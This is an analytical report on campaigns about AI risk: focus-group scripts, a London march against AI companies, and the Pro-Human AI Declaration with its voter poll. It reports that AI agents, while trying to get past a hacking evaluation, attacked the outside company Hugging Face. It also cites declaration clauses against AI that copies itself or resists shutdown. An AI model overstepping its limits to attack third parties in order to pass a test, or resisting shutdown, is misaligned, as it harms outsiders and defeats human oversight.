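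The tests also can't show that bridging is better than a direct warning, because no group heard about Hugging Face without first hearing about jobs and children. The incident might have been just as persuasive alone. The July result is clearer, since present harms followed by expert warnings failed to persuade conservatives. That counts against the idea that people worried about jobs will start to worry about catastrophe just because a speaker moves from one to the other.

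### Who was in the groups

Engagious chose participants by sex and political views. It does not report how they felt about generative AI, though the complaint about "dumber" shows that some used it. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults, 46% used AI at least weekly and 44% hardly ever or never did, so ordinary recruitment would have brought in both groups.

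It would probably also have brought in some people who detest AI. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* found that 71% of American voters view AI's effect on society negatively, with 36% calling it "a big threat" and 35% "concerning". It adds that many "hate AI with a visceral passion". Engagious did not separate such people from the rest, and they might react quite differently from someone who dislikes data centres and uses ChatGPT every day.

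This general dislike could explain why participants doubted the promises in the opposition script but came to believe the warnings. They may have been more willing to accept bad news about AI than good news. If so, the Hugging Face story confirmed what they already felt about AI companies and would be less persuasive to someone who enjoys the technology.

A focus group also keeps people listening longer than a conversation would. Participants in a dial test who dislike a passage turn the dial down and stay for the next one, whereas Dexsin's acquaintances could drop the subject. The incident may well hold a reluctant listener's attention, since it has already happened, but these sessions didn't test that.

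### Support for rules without fear of catastrophe

Participants in the first round supported all six policy measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe:

- The Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks.
- AI companies would have to report worrying incidents.
- Companies would need a "kill switch" to turn AI off in a crisis.
- The United States would impose stronger export controls on AI chips.
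- States could pass AI safety laws if Congress did nothing.
- Citizens would have more say over data centres.

The first of these resembles a real proposal. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* describes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from two senators, one from each party, that would set up such a testing programme.

Someone with no fear of extinction could easily support the list because they object to a data centre near their home and want a say, or because they fear China and want to keep advanced chips from it. Conservatives were more worried than liberals about other countries using chips against the United States. Some conservative men also feared that American rules would leave China unrestricted, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. ControlAI wants treaties too, but these men came to the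 idea because they saw China as a rival.

Liberals had a different doubt. They liked the specific measures, but some expected companies to ignore them or government to enforce them badly. "Who's regulating the regulators?" one woman asked. Describing the danger more vividly doesn't address her concern, and could make her doubt even more that officials can cope with it.

Wilson's pilot study had a faintly similar result: 32% of readers said they had become "much more supportive" of regulation, but only 21% said they were "much more concerned" about catastrophic risks. These changes are self-reported, with the usual problems of self-reports. Still, both projects suggest that support for regulation can grow or exist without much fear of catastrophe.

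A campaign that wants only these six measures may not need the part of the script about catastrophe. That part matters more for demands that require sacrifices from people or that everyday complaints can't justify. None of the six measures would prohibit superintelligence, so the tests don't show whether people who had heard the Hugging Face story would support a prohibition. Fear of catastrophe might also make people push harder for measures they already favour, but Engagious doesn't report what participants did after the session.

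### Vivid stories and true ones

The July script reported three men's fears, while the August script told a story. The experiment that compared stories about single victims with statistics gives some reason to think that this change alone could have helped. The researchers attributed the extra concern the stories raised to their vividness, based on a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through another measured factor.

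The analysis doesn't prove that vividness was the cause, because the researchers assigned people to stories, not to levels of vividness. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), who studied why people respond more strongly to identifiable victims than to statistical ones, warned that the two differ in several ways, any of which could explain the stronger response.

The most compelling story in the experiment was about a victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. It was the only story the researchers had not taken from the news, since it was set in the future. This seems to conflict with Engagious's conclusion that people need a real example. Perhaps readers can believe the story because they already know that nerve agents exist and kill people. They have no such familiar precedent for an AI that acts against its makers, so a documented case may matter more for that risk. Researchers could test this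 by presenting the events at Hugging Face as fact to some people and as a scenario to others.

The victim of the Hugging Face attack was a company that most people have never heard of. The deaths of Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer are far more vivid, but they lead listeners towards rules about children and chatbots. A campaigner may have to choose between a story that listeners feel strongly about and one closer to the danger they are being asked to prevent.

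### Remembering only the hack

The main risk in using the incident is that people will see it as just cybercrime. Newspapers accurately called it a hacking incident, and the familiar responses to hacking are better security and punishment for those responsible. A listener could be horrified, demand both, and give no further thought to superintelligence. Even Cal Newport, who knew the subject well, saw in the attack a future of "cyber mayhem" rather than catastrophe.

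One of the independent investigators drew a much larger conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, whose subtitle calls the attack a "major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". To get from the attack to that conclusion, a listener has to believe that later agents will be more capable, that developers may fail to control them too, and, hardest of all, that such a failure could be too large for anyone to correct. The script covers this in its list of future problems, but listeners remember a story more easily than items on a list.

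The agents' motive may help speakers connect present harms to catastrophe. According to the Washington Examiner, the agents were trying to work out how to get past a common hacking evaluation. Nobody had told them to hate or harm anyone, but they attacked Hugging Face, an outside company, for the sake of a test. Without this detail, the agents sound like ordinary criminals. A speaker who includes it can explain that the same indifference would be far more dangerous in a machine that people could not stop.

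## Sharing a platform with critics of present harms: a London march and a US declaration

Engagious wrote a single script in which one speaker covers both present harms and catastrophe. In early 2026, campaigners who fear extinction tried working with people who already speak about present harms for their own reasons. They organised a march in London with critics of today's AI, and in the United States they gathered unions, churches and political commentators behind a list of principles. Both campaigns rely on people opposing AI companies together without agreeing on why, an approach the LessWrong conversation guide recommends.

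### The march through King's Cross

On 28 February 2026, marchers met near OpenAI's London office for the March Against the Machines and walked past the offices of Meta, Google DeepMind and Google. PauseAI UK, which wants a worldwide pause in the development of the most advanced AI, organised the march with Pull the Plug, a new British group concerned mainly with AI's present effects, and several smaller groups. In its invitation, PauseAI called it the first coalition march of AI activist groups.

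The partners kept separate demands. PauseAI asked the head of every AI company to declare support for "a pause in principle", which meant promising to stop if every competitor stopped at the same time and independent auditors checked compliance with a treaty. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already told a reporter he would support such a pause. On its homepage, Pull The Plug asked the British government to fund citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear from experts and then make binding decisions about AI. The coalition's official statement, summarised in MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026), listed both demands.

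PauseAI wants a pause, while Pull the Plug wants the public to decide through an assembly. The two demands could conflict, because an assembly might decide against a pause, but the partners can ignore this until the government grants one of them.

The signs were just as varied. One read "Stop the slop" and another "EXTINCTION=BAD". Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* describes three picture-book authors and illustrators with a flag that said "AI is the thief of everything", which one of them had spent six hours making. Outside Meta, the host asked whether the crowd trusted technology companies to protect their jobs, their data and their children, and got a loud "no" each time. In *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, a mocking column for The Spectator, Evans (2026) reports that a student started the chant "If they build Big AI, every one of us will die" and that the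 marchers took it up enthusiastically.

Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer's report, gives a much higher figure for turnout at the march than the press release from PauseAI (2026) does.

| Source | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Evans | 100 | The rally before the march set off |
| Transformer | About 300 | The march at its peak |
| PauseAI | More than 300 | The march |
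| Pull the Plug, quoted by Transformer | 500 | The whole day, including an assembly afterwards |
| Extinction Rebellion UK | "Thousands" | The march |

All but the last of these are consistent with a march of about 300 people, some of whom came for only part of the day. That is tiny for a London protest, but a PauseAI protest the previous summer drew only a few dozen.

### One conclusion, reached for different reasons

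Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI Global, told the marchers they did not agree on everything. He listed their concerns as safety, ethics, labour, democracy, art and human dignity, and said they had all reached the same conclusion, "slow down". Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of both Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion, told Transformer that campaigners could talk about AI's current effects and less likely but very serious scenarios without playing one off against the other.

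Fournes argued that if people with such different starting points all want AI to slow down, others should listen. This is reasonable if they all mean the same thing by slowing down, but some of them didn't. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer wrote that the marchers "were asking for a pause", and explained that she wanted time for people to decide together what they are building. PauseAI wants companies to stop until somebody knows how to build powerful AI safely. If a citizens' assembly approved further development next spring, the pause she wanted would end, but PauseAI would still want companies to stop.

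She also wrote that people on the march felt a "loss of control", by which she meant that AI was arriving in workplaces, schools and public services before anyone had asked for it. Seismic's focus groups used the phrase in a similar sense.

When a passer-by asked for her biggest fears about AI, she thought first of warfare, surveillance and powerful systems that society cannot govern. But she began with data centres and their use of energy and water, because these were easier to explain to a stranger. The man then admitted that he was a lawyer and worried about his own job. The conversation was friendly and covered several of the march's subjects but, by her account, not extinction.

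Pull the Plug's homepage mentions catastrophe after copied art, lost jobs and teenagers who confide in chatbots. It refers to experts who worry about what would happen if AI "goes rogue" once it is part of essential infrastructure. Here the danger comes from depending on AI, so readers can accept it without believing in superintelligence. But readers who think of AI as unreliable software could take it as a warning about breakdowns.

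Autonomous weapons may be a subject both groups can share. Irina Tavera, PauseAI's organising director, spoke at the march about their dangers. Transformer reports that in unpublished research by Social Change Lab, they were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. Companies and armies are already developing these weapons, and people can easily imagine them causing mass death.

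PauseAI UK called the march a great success because it brought together two camps with a history of opposing each other, and said that the two main groups came in equal numbers. That is a success in cooperation and turnout, but nobody surveyed the marchers, so there is no way to tell whether the march made the illustrators more worried about extinction or PauseAI's supporters more worried about AI's effects on illustrators.

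### Hearing hype at a protest against AI companies

One marcher thought the protest itself was promoting AI. In *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, the marcher complained of "a lot of AI hype from speakers and organisers", who praised AI as transformative even while warning against it. The marcher regards AI as a marketing term for many different technologies, often badly used, and considers warnings of doom "always detached from where people are most likely to experience 'AI' in real life".

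The critics of SciShow's video had objected to a sponsor and suspected that AI companies were behind it. Nobody on the march was selling anything, and the speakers denounced the companies outside their offices. This marcher still raised the hype objection, which was about the claim itself rather than who was making it. Anyone who warns that AI could kill everyone has to say that AI is, or will be, extremely powerful, and the companies say the same, so being open about funding can't answer the objection.

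PauseAI had also given such a listener reasons for doubt. Its invitation cites the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic as people who acknowledge extreme risks, and it mainly demands another statement from company heads. The marcher thought it "completely futile" to hope that these companies would show their morality by welcoming regulation. PauseAI's press release adds that, if companies build a superintelligence, "most experts" put the chance of human extinction between 10% and 50%. The median estimate among AI researchers in the 2023 survey was only 5%, although that question did not assume that anyone would build a superintelligence.

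Still, the marcher had turned up, found the crowd more varied than its figureheads, and saw potential in it. Someone who thinks the speakers exaggerate can still march behind them, which is more than a video maker can ask of a sceptical viewer.

A marcher from the other wing, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, complained that speeches on monopolies, nuclear power and threats to children overshadowed the few references to extinction. This person still thought well of PauseAI but would probably not join another march it ran with a partner they disliked.

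The march ended in a Bloomsbury church hall, where the campaign group Assemble had organised a people's assembly, according to Real Media. At one table, three people feared extinction most and three feared other things. Another table reported that its members all agreed people should be able to hide the chatbot buttons in apps such as WhatsApp. This shows how small a shared demand can become when everyone has to accept it.

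Evans had no sympathy with any of them. He had heard the chant that everyone would die, but most of his reply was about jobs. He recalled experts in the 1970s who predicted that the silicon chip would leave nearly everyone in Britain out of work by 1999, and argued that new technology creates more jobs than it destroys. His answer isn't surprising, because the speeches he describes were about regulation, killer drones, attention spans and energy, and an onlooker at a march with many messages can choose which one to answer.

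### "Race to replace" as a single sequence

Four days after the march, on 4 March, the Future of Life Institute announced a declaration that tries to give such a coalition one message. *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, Attack of the Fanboy's summary of a report by The Verge, describes how about 90 political, religious and union leaders met at a New Orleans hotel in January. They learned who else was coming only when they arrived. The organisers deliberately left out the AI industry, whose executives had attended the institute's 2017 conference at Asilomar. Their absence makes it somewhat harder to suspect the declaration of serving AI companies.

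*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) describes the present course of AI in its preamble as a "race to replace". It says machines replace people as "creators, counselors, caregivers and companions, then in most jobs and decision-making roles", while power passes to "unaccountable institutions and their machines". It adds that an influential fringe even wants to alter or replace humanity.

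The word "then" turns a list of complaints into stages. An image generator that takes an illustrator's commissions belongs to the first stage, along with a chatbot that stands in for a friend or a counsellor. Lost jobs come next, followed by the loss of decisions that people used to make. On this account, a reader who is angry about generated art has noticed the start of a larger process. Saying so treats her complaint with more respect than calling it a distraction. It also answers the objection that superintelligence has nothing to do with the AI people know, because it presents both as replacing people.

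The preamble does not make the case for each step in this sequence. The fact that a company replaces illustrators to save money does not show that AI will come to make decisions for governments. The final stage is also ambiguous, because "unaccountable institutions and their machines" may suggest either machines that nobody can control or billionaires who have full control of their machines. Someone who already blames billionaires can agree with every stage without coming to worry about superintelligence.

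Even supporters of the declaration used "replace" in different senses. Max Tegmark, who helped coordinate the project, told AFP that companies openly want a superintelligence that could "replace every human job" (*Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*, Dawn, 2026). The institute's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), quotes Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, who accuses Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project" to supplant the human person and the family. Neither man mentions extinction in these remarks.

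### Thirty-three principles and a very mixed list of names

Under the preamble come principles in five themes:

| Theme | Principles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping Humans in Charge | 7 | An off-switch for powerful AI, no race to superintelligence |
| Avoiding Concentration of Power | 6 | No AI monopolies, widely shared benefits |
| Protecting the Human Experience | 7 | Labels on AI-generated content, safety tests for chatbots |
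| Human Agency and Liberty | 6 | No legal personhood for AI, rights over personal data |
| Responsibility and Accountability for AI Companies | 7 | Liability for developers, criminal penalties for some executives |

The institute counts 33 principles and AFP counted 34. The published text has 33.

The clause on superintelligence repeats, almost word for word, the conditional prohibition in the institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. Another clause rules out AI that can copy itself, improve itself without human involvement, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. These two clauses and the off-switch principle come closest to addressing what Soares and Yudkowsky fear. But the declaration doesn't use the word "extinction", which appeared in the context paragraph of the 2025 statement.

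The principles also don't address the copying of art. "Creators" are the first people in the sequence, but no principle requires a company to ask or pay artists before training a model on their work. The data clause gives people rights over their personal data in training sets, which would not normally include a painting. Under the principles, an illustrator would get labels on generated pictures and perhaps a share in the prosperity AI creates.

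The list of supporters that the institute published with its poll includes Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, as well as Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders signed, as did PauseAI, ControlAI and the Seismic Foundation. Yoshua Bengio and Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer, both signed.

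They agreed to less than the list suggests. Only the institute signed the preamble, so no other signatory endorsed the sequence of replacement. According to the sentence after the preamble, the signatories "agree with the spirit" of the principles. This wording left room for the Project Liberty Institute to say that it strongly supports the vision but that some provisions on liability and competition need more work. A church or a union could have similar reservations about superintelligence without mentioning them.

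### A poll of opposing statements

The institute also polled 1,004 likely American voters on 19 and 20 February. According to Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 80% preferred a "pro-human" approach to AI and 10% preferred a fast, lightly regulated one. Support for the "pro-human" approach was 89% among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 73% among Trump voters.

The poll has a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. A simple random sample of 1,004 people would have a margin of about 3.1, but weighting the sample to resemble the electorate reduced its precision to that of a random sample of about 435. The margin hardly matters when one side leads by 70 points, and the wording of the question matters much more.

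For several of the results, voters chose between two opposing statements:

| More popular statement | Less popular statement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI serves people, humans stay in charge, and society protects children, privacy and relationships and holds companies to account | AI moves fast, engineers provide most of the safety, and markets decide what works | 80% to 10% |
| People decide what to hand over to AI and can stop it | AI gets more independence, for speed and scale | 77% to 11% |
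| Children and relationships need protection from AI | AI may act as a tutor, coach or companion without strict limits | 73% to 15% |
| Companies answer for harms, under clear standards | Companies answer only for real negligence and fraud | 72% to 15% |
| Prevent monopolies and share the benefits | Concentration is natural, and policy should not punish size | 69% to 16% |

Pollsters pair opposing statements because many people tend to agree with whatever statement they hear, and a choice between two opposites removes that habit from the result. But the choice is fair only if both statements are. The first statement in the table combines at least five popular aims and mentions no drawbacks, such as slower medical progress or higher prices. A parent who wants AI to advance quickly but wants chatbots kept away from children must choose one statement, and will probably choose the one that mentions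 children. Someone who cares only about privacy will probably choose it too. The poll then counts both people as supporters of every aim in the statement.

The other pairs have less bundling and also produced lopsided results, which suggests that bundling doesn't fully explain the 80%. But they have a milder form of the same imbalance, since few people would volunteer that they want AI to have more independence "for speed and scale". A pair that set strict licensing against quick approval for medical AI would have been a harder test.

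The institute also asked voters to rate individual principles, and here the tendency to agree could have raised the figures. The published results cover 19 principles, including an off-switch (83% agreed), labels on AI-generated content (77%) and criminal penalties for some executives (77%). The prohibition of superintelligence got the least agreement, at 69%, but this was only two points below the next lowest, on companies using AI to escape liability. Only 9% disagreed with the prohibition, and some voters may have been reluctant to do so because it meant telling a pollster that companies should be allowed to build superintelligence before scientists think it safe.

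These results don't show how many voters fear extinction or what they pictured when they read "superintelligence". The press release also describes the poll loosely. Hardin calls "Humanity must remain in control of AI" the most popular principle, with 83%, and a principle on exploiting children the second, with 77%. In the published results, 85% agreed that humans should be able to understand, guide, limit and override AI, and several other principles had more support than the one on children.

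### What each coalition asks people to believe

Marchers did not have to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. An illustrator could carry her flag next to a sign about extinction even if she thought the risk was science fiction. Each group kept its own message, so people who came for PauseAI, and everyone near them, heard "extinction" said plainly. The drawback was that no listener got a single account of how stolen art and extinction are connected, and the hostile columnist and the friendly volunteer could each interpret the march as they liked.

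The declaration gives everyone the same account, but it omits the word "extinction". Signing it means accepting at least the spirit of a prohibition on superintelligence, which the illustrator did not have to do to join the march. A person can accept that because they think superintelligence would take every job, enrich a few companies or offend against human dignity. Bannon, Beck and Rice had already signed the 2025 statement, which does name possible human extinction, so some of these allies were at least willing to be associated with the idea. There is no evidence of whether many of the unions and family groups would be.

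This has a political advantage. Trippenbach and colleagues hope anger about present harms will lead to rules that also reduce catastrophic risk, but such rules could leave out superintelligence entirely. The US declaration contains the prohibition, and a teachers' union has publicly endorsed its spirit before any bargaining begins. But the prohibition is one of 33 principles, and legislators will choose among them. A teachers' union has strong reasons to fight for the clauses on children but few to hold out for the one on superintelligence, unless its members come to think superintelligence is both possible and dangerous.

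### Both coalitions later in 2026

The first government project that followed was about chatbots. On 9 March the Future of Life Institute announced that Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, had directed state agencies to work with the institute on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. These measures are useful for the families on the list but do nothing about superintelligence. The institute was also spending up to $8 million on Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign in five states.

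The campaign group Ekō then sought signatures from the public. Its sign-up page, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), opened with Elon Musk and Sam Altman racing to conquer AI. It said AI should enrich humanity, "not wipe us out", and called for laws against "runaway AI". Another version of the page, *Pro Human Declaration*, contains neither phrase and sets a target of one million names. It opens with billionaires who infiltrate government and rake in profits. Both versions mention surveillance, addicted children and slop. Neither uses the word "superintelligence" or "extinction", so a person can sign after reading about slop and learn of the proposed prohibition only by opening the declaration itself.

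The partners in the London march came to disagree over tactics. A Guardian report from October, reposted as Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, describes members of Pull the Plug interrupting a technology industry dinner and shouting about Nvidia and Palantir. Fournes called disruptive direct action "extremely counterproductive", because it would let AI companies portray the whole movement as criminals. According to the report, Pull the Plug's anonymous funder works in the AI industry. That may surprise marchers who suspect that talk of catastrophic risk is industry hype, because Pull the Plug talks mostly about present harms.

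PauseAI UK held another march in London that autumn. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* names no other organiser, and the three marchers it quotes all spoke of extinction or superintelligence. The reporter chose these three from hundreds of marchers, so illustrators may have been there too. Pull the Plug was meanwhile planning its own national demonstration, according to its *About Us* page, which says the group is not "anti-AI".

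Meanwhile, news events had helped persuade some people that catastrophic risk was a serious concern. After the attack on Hugging Face, the number of people volunteering for PauseAI each week doubled to about 100, and it reached 681 in the week Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Pull the Plug gained from the same news. Emma, a 28-year-old bartender who filmed the interrupted dinner, told the Guardian that the attack and Coxon's warning had alarmed her about catastrophic risk. She joined Pull the Plug, whose homepage in February had given that risk one sentence, after copied art, jobs and chatbots.
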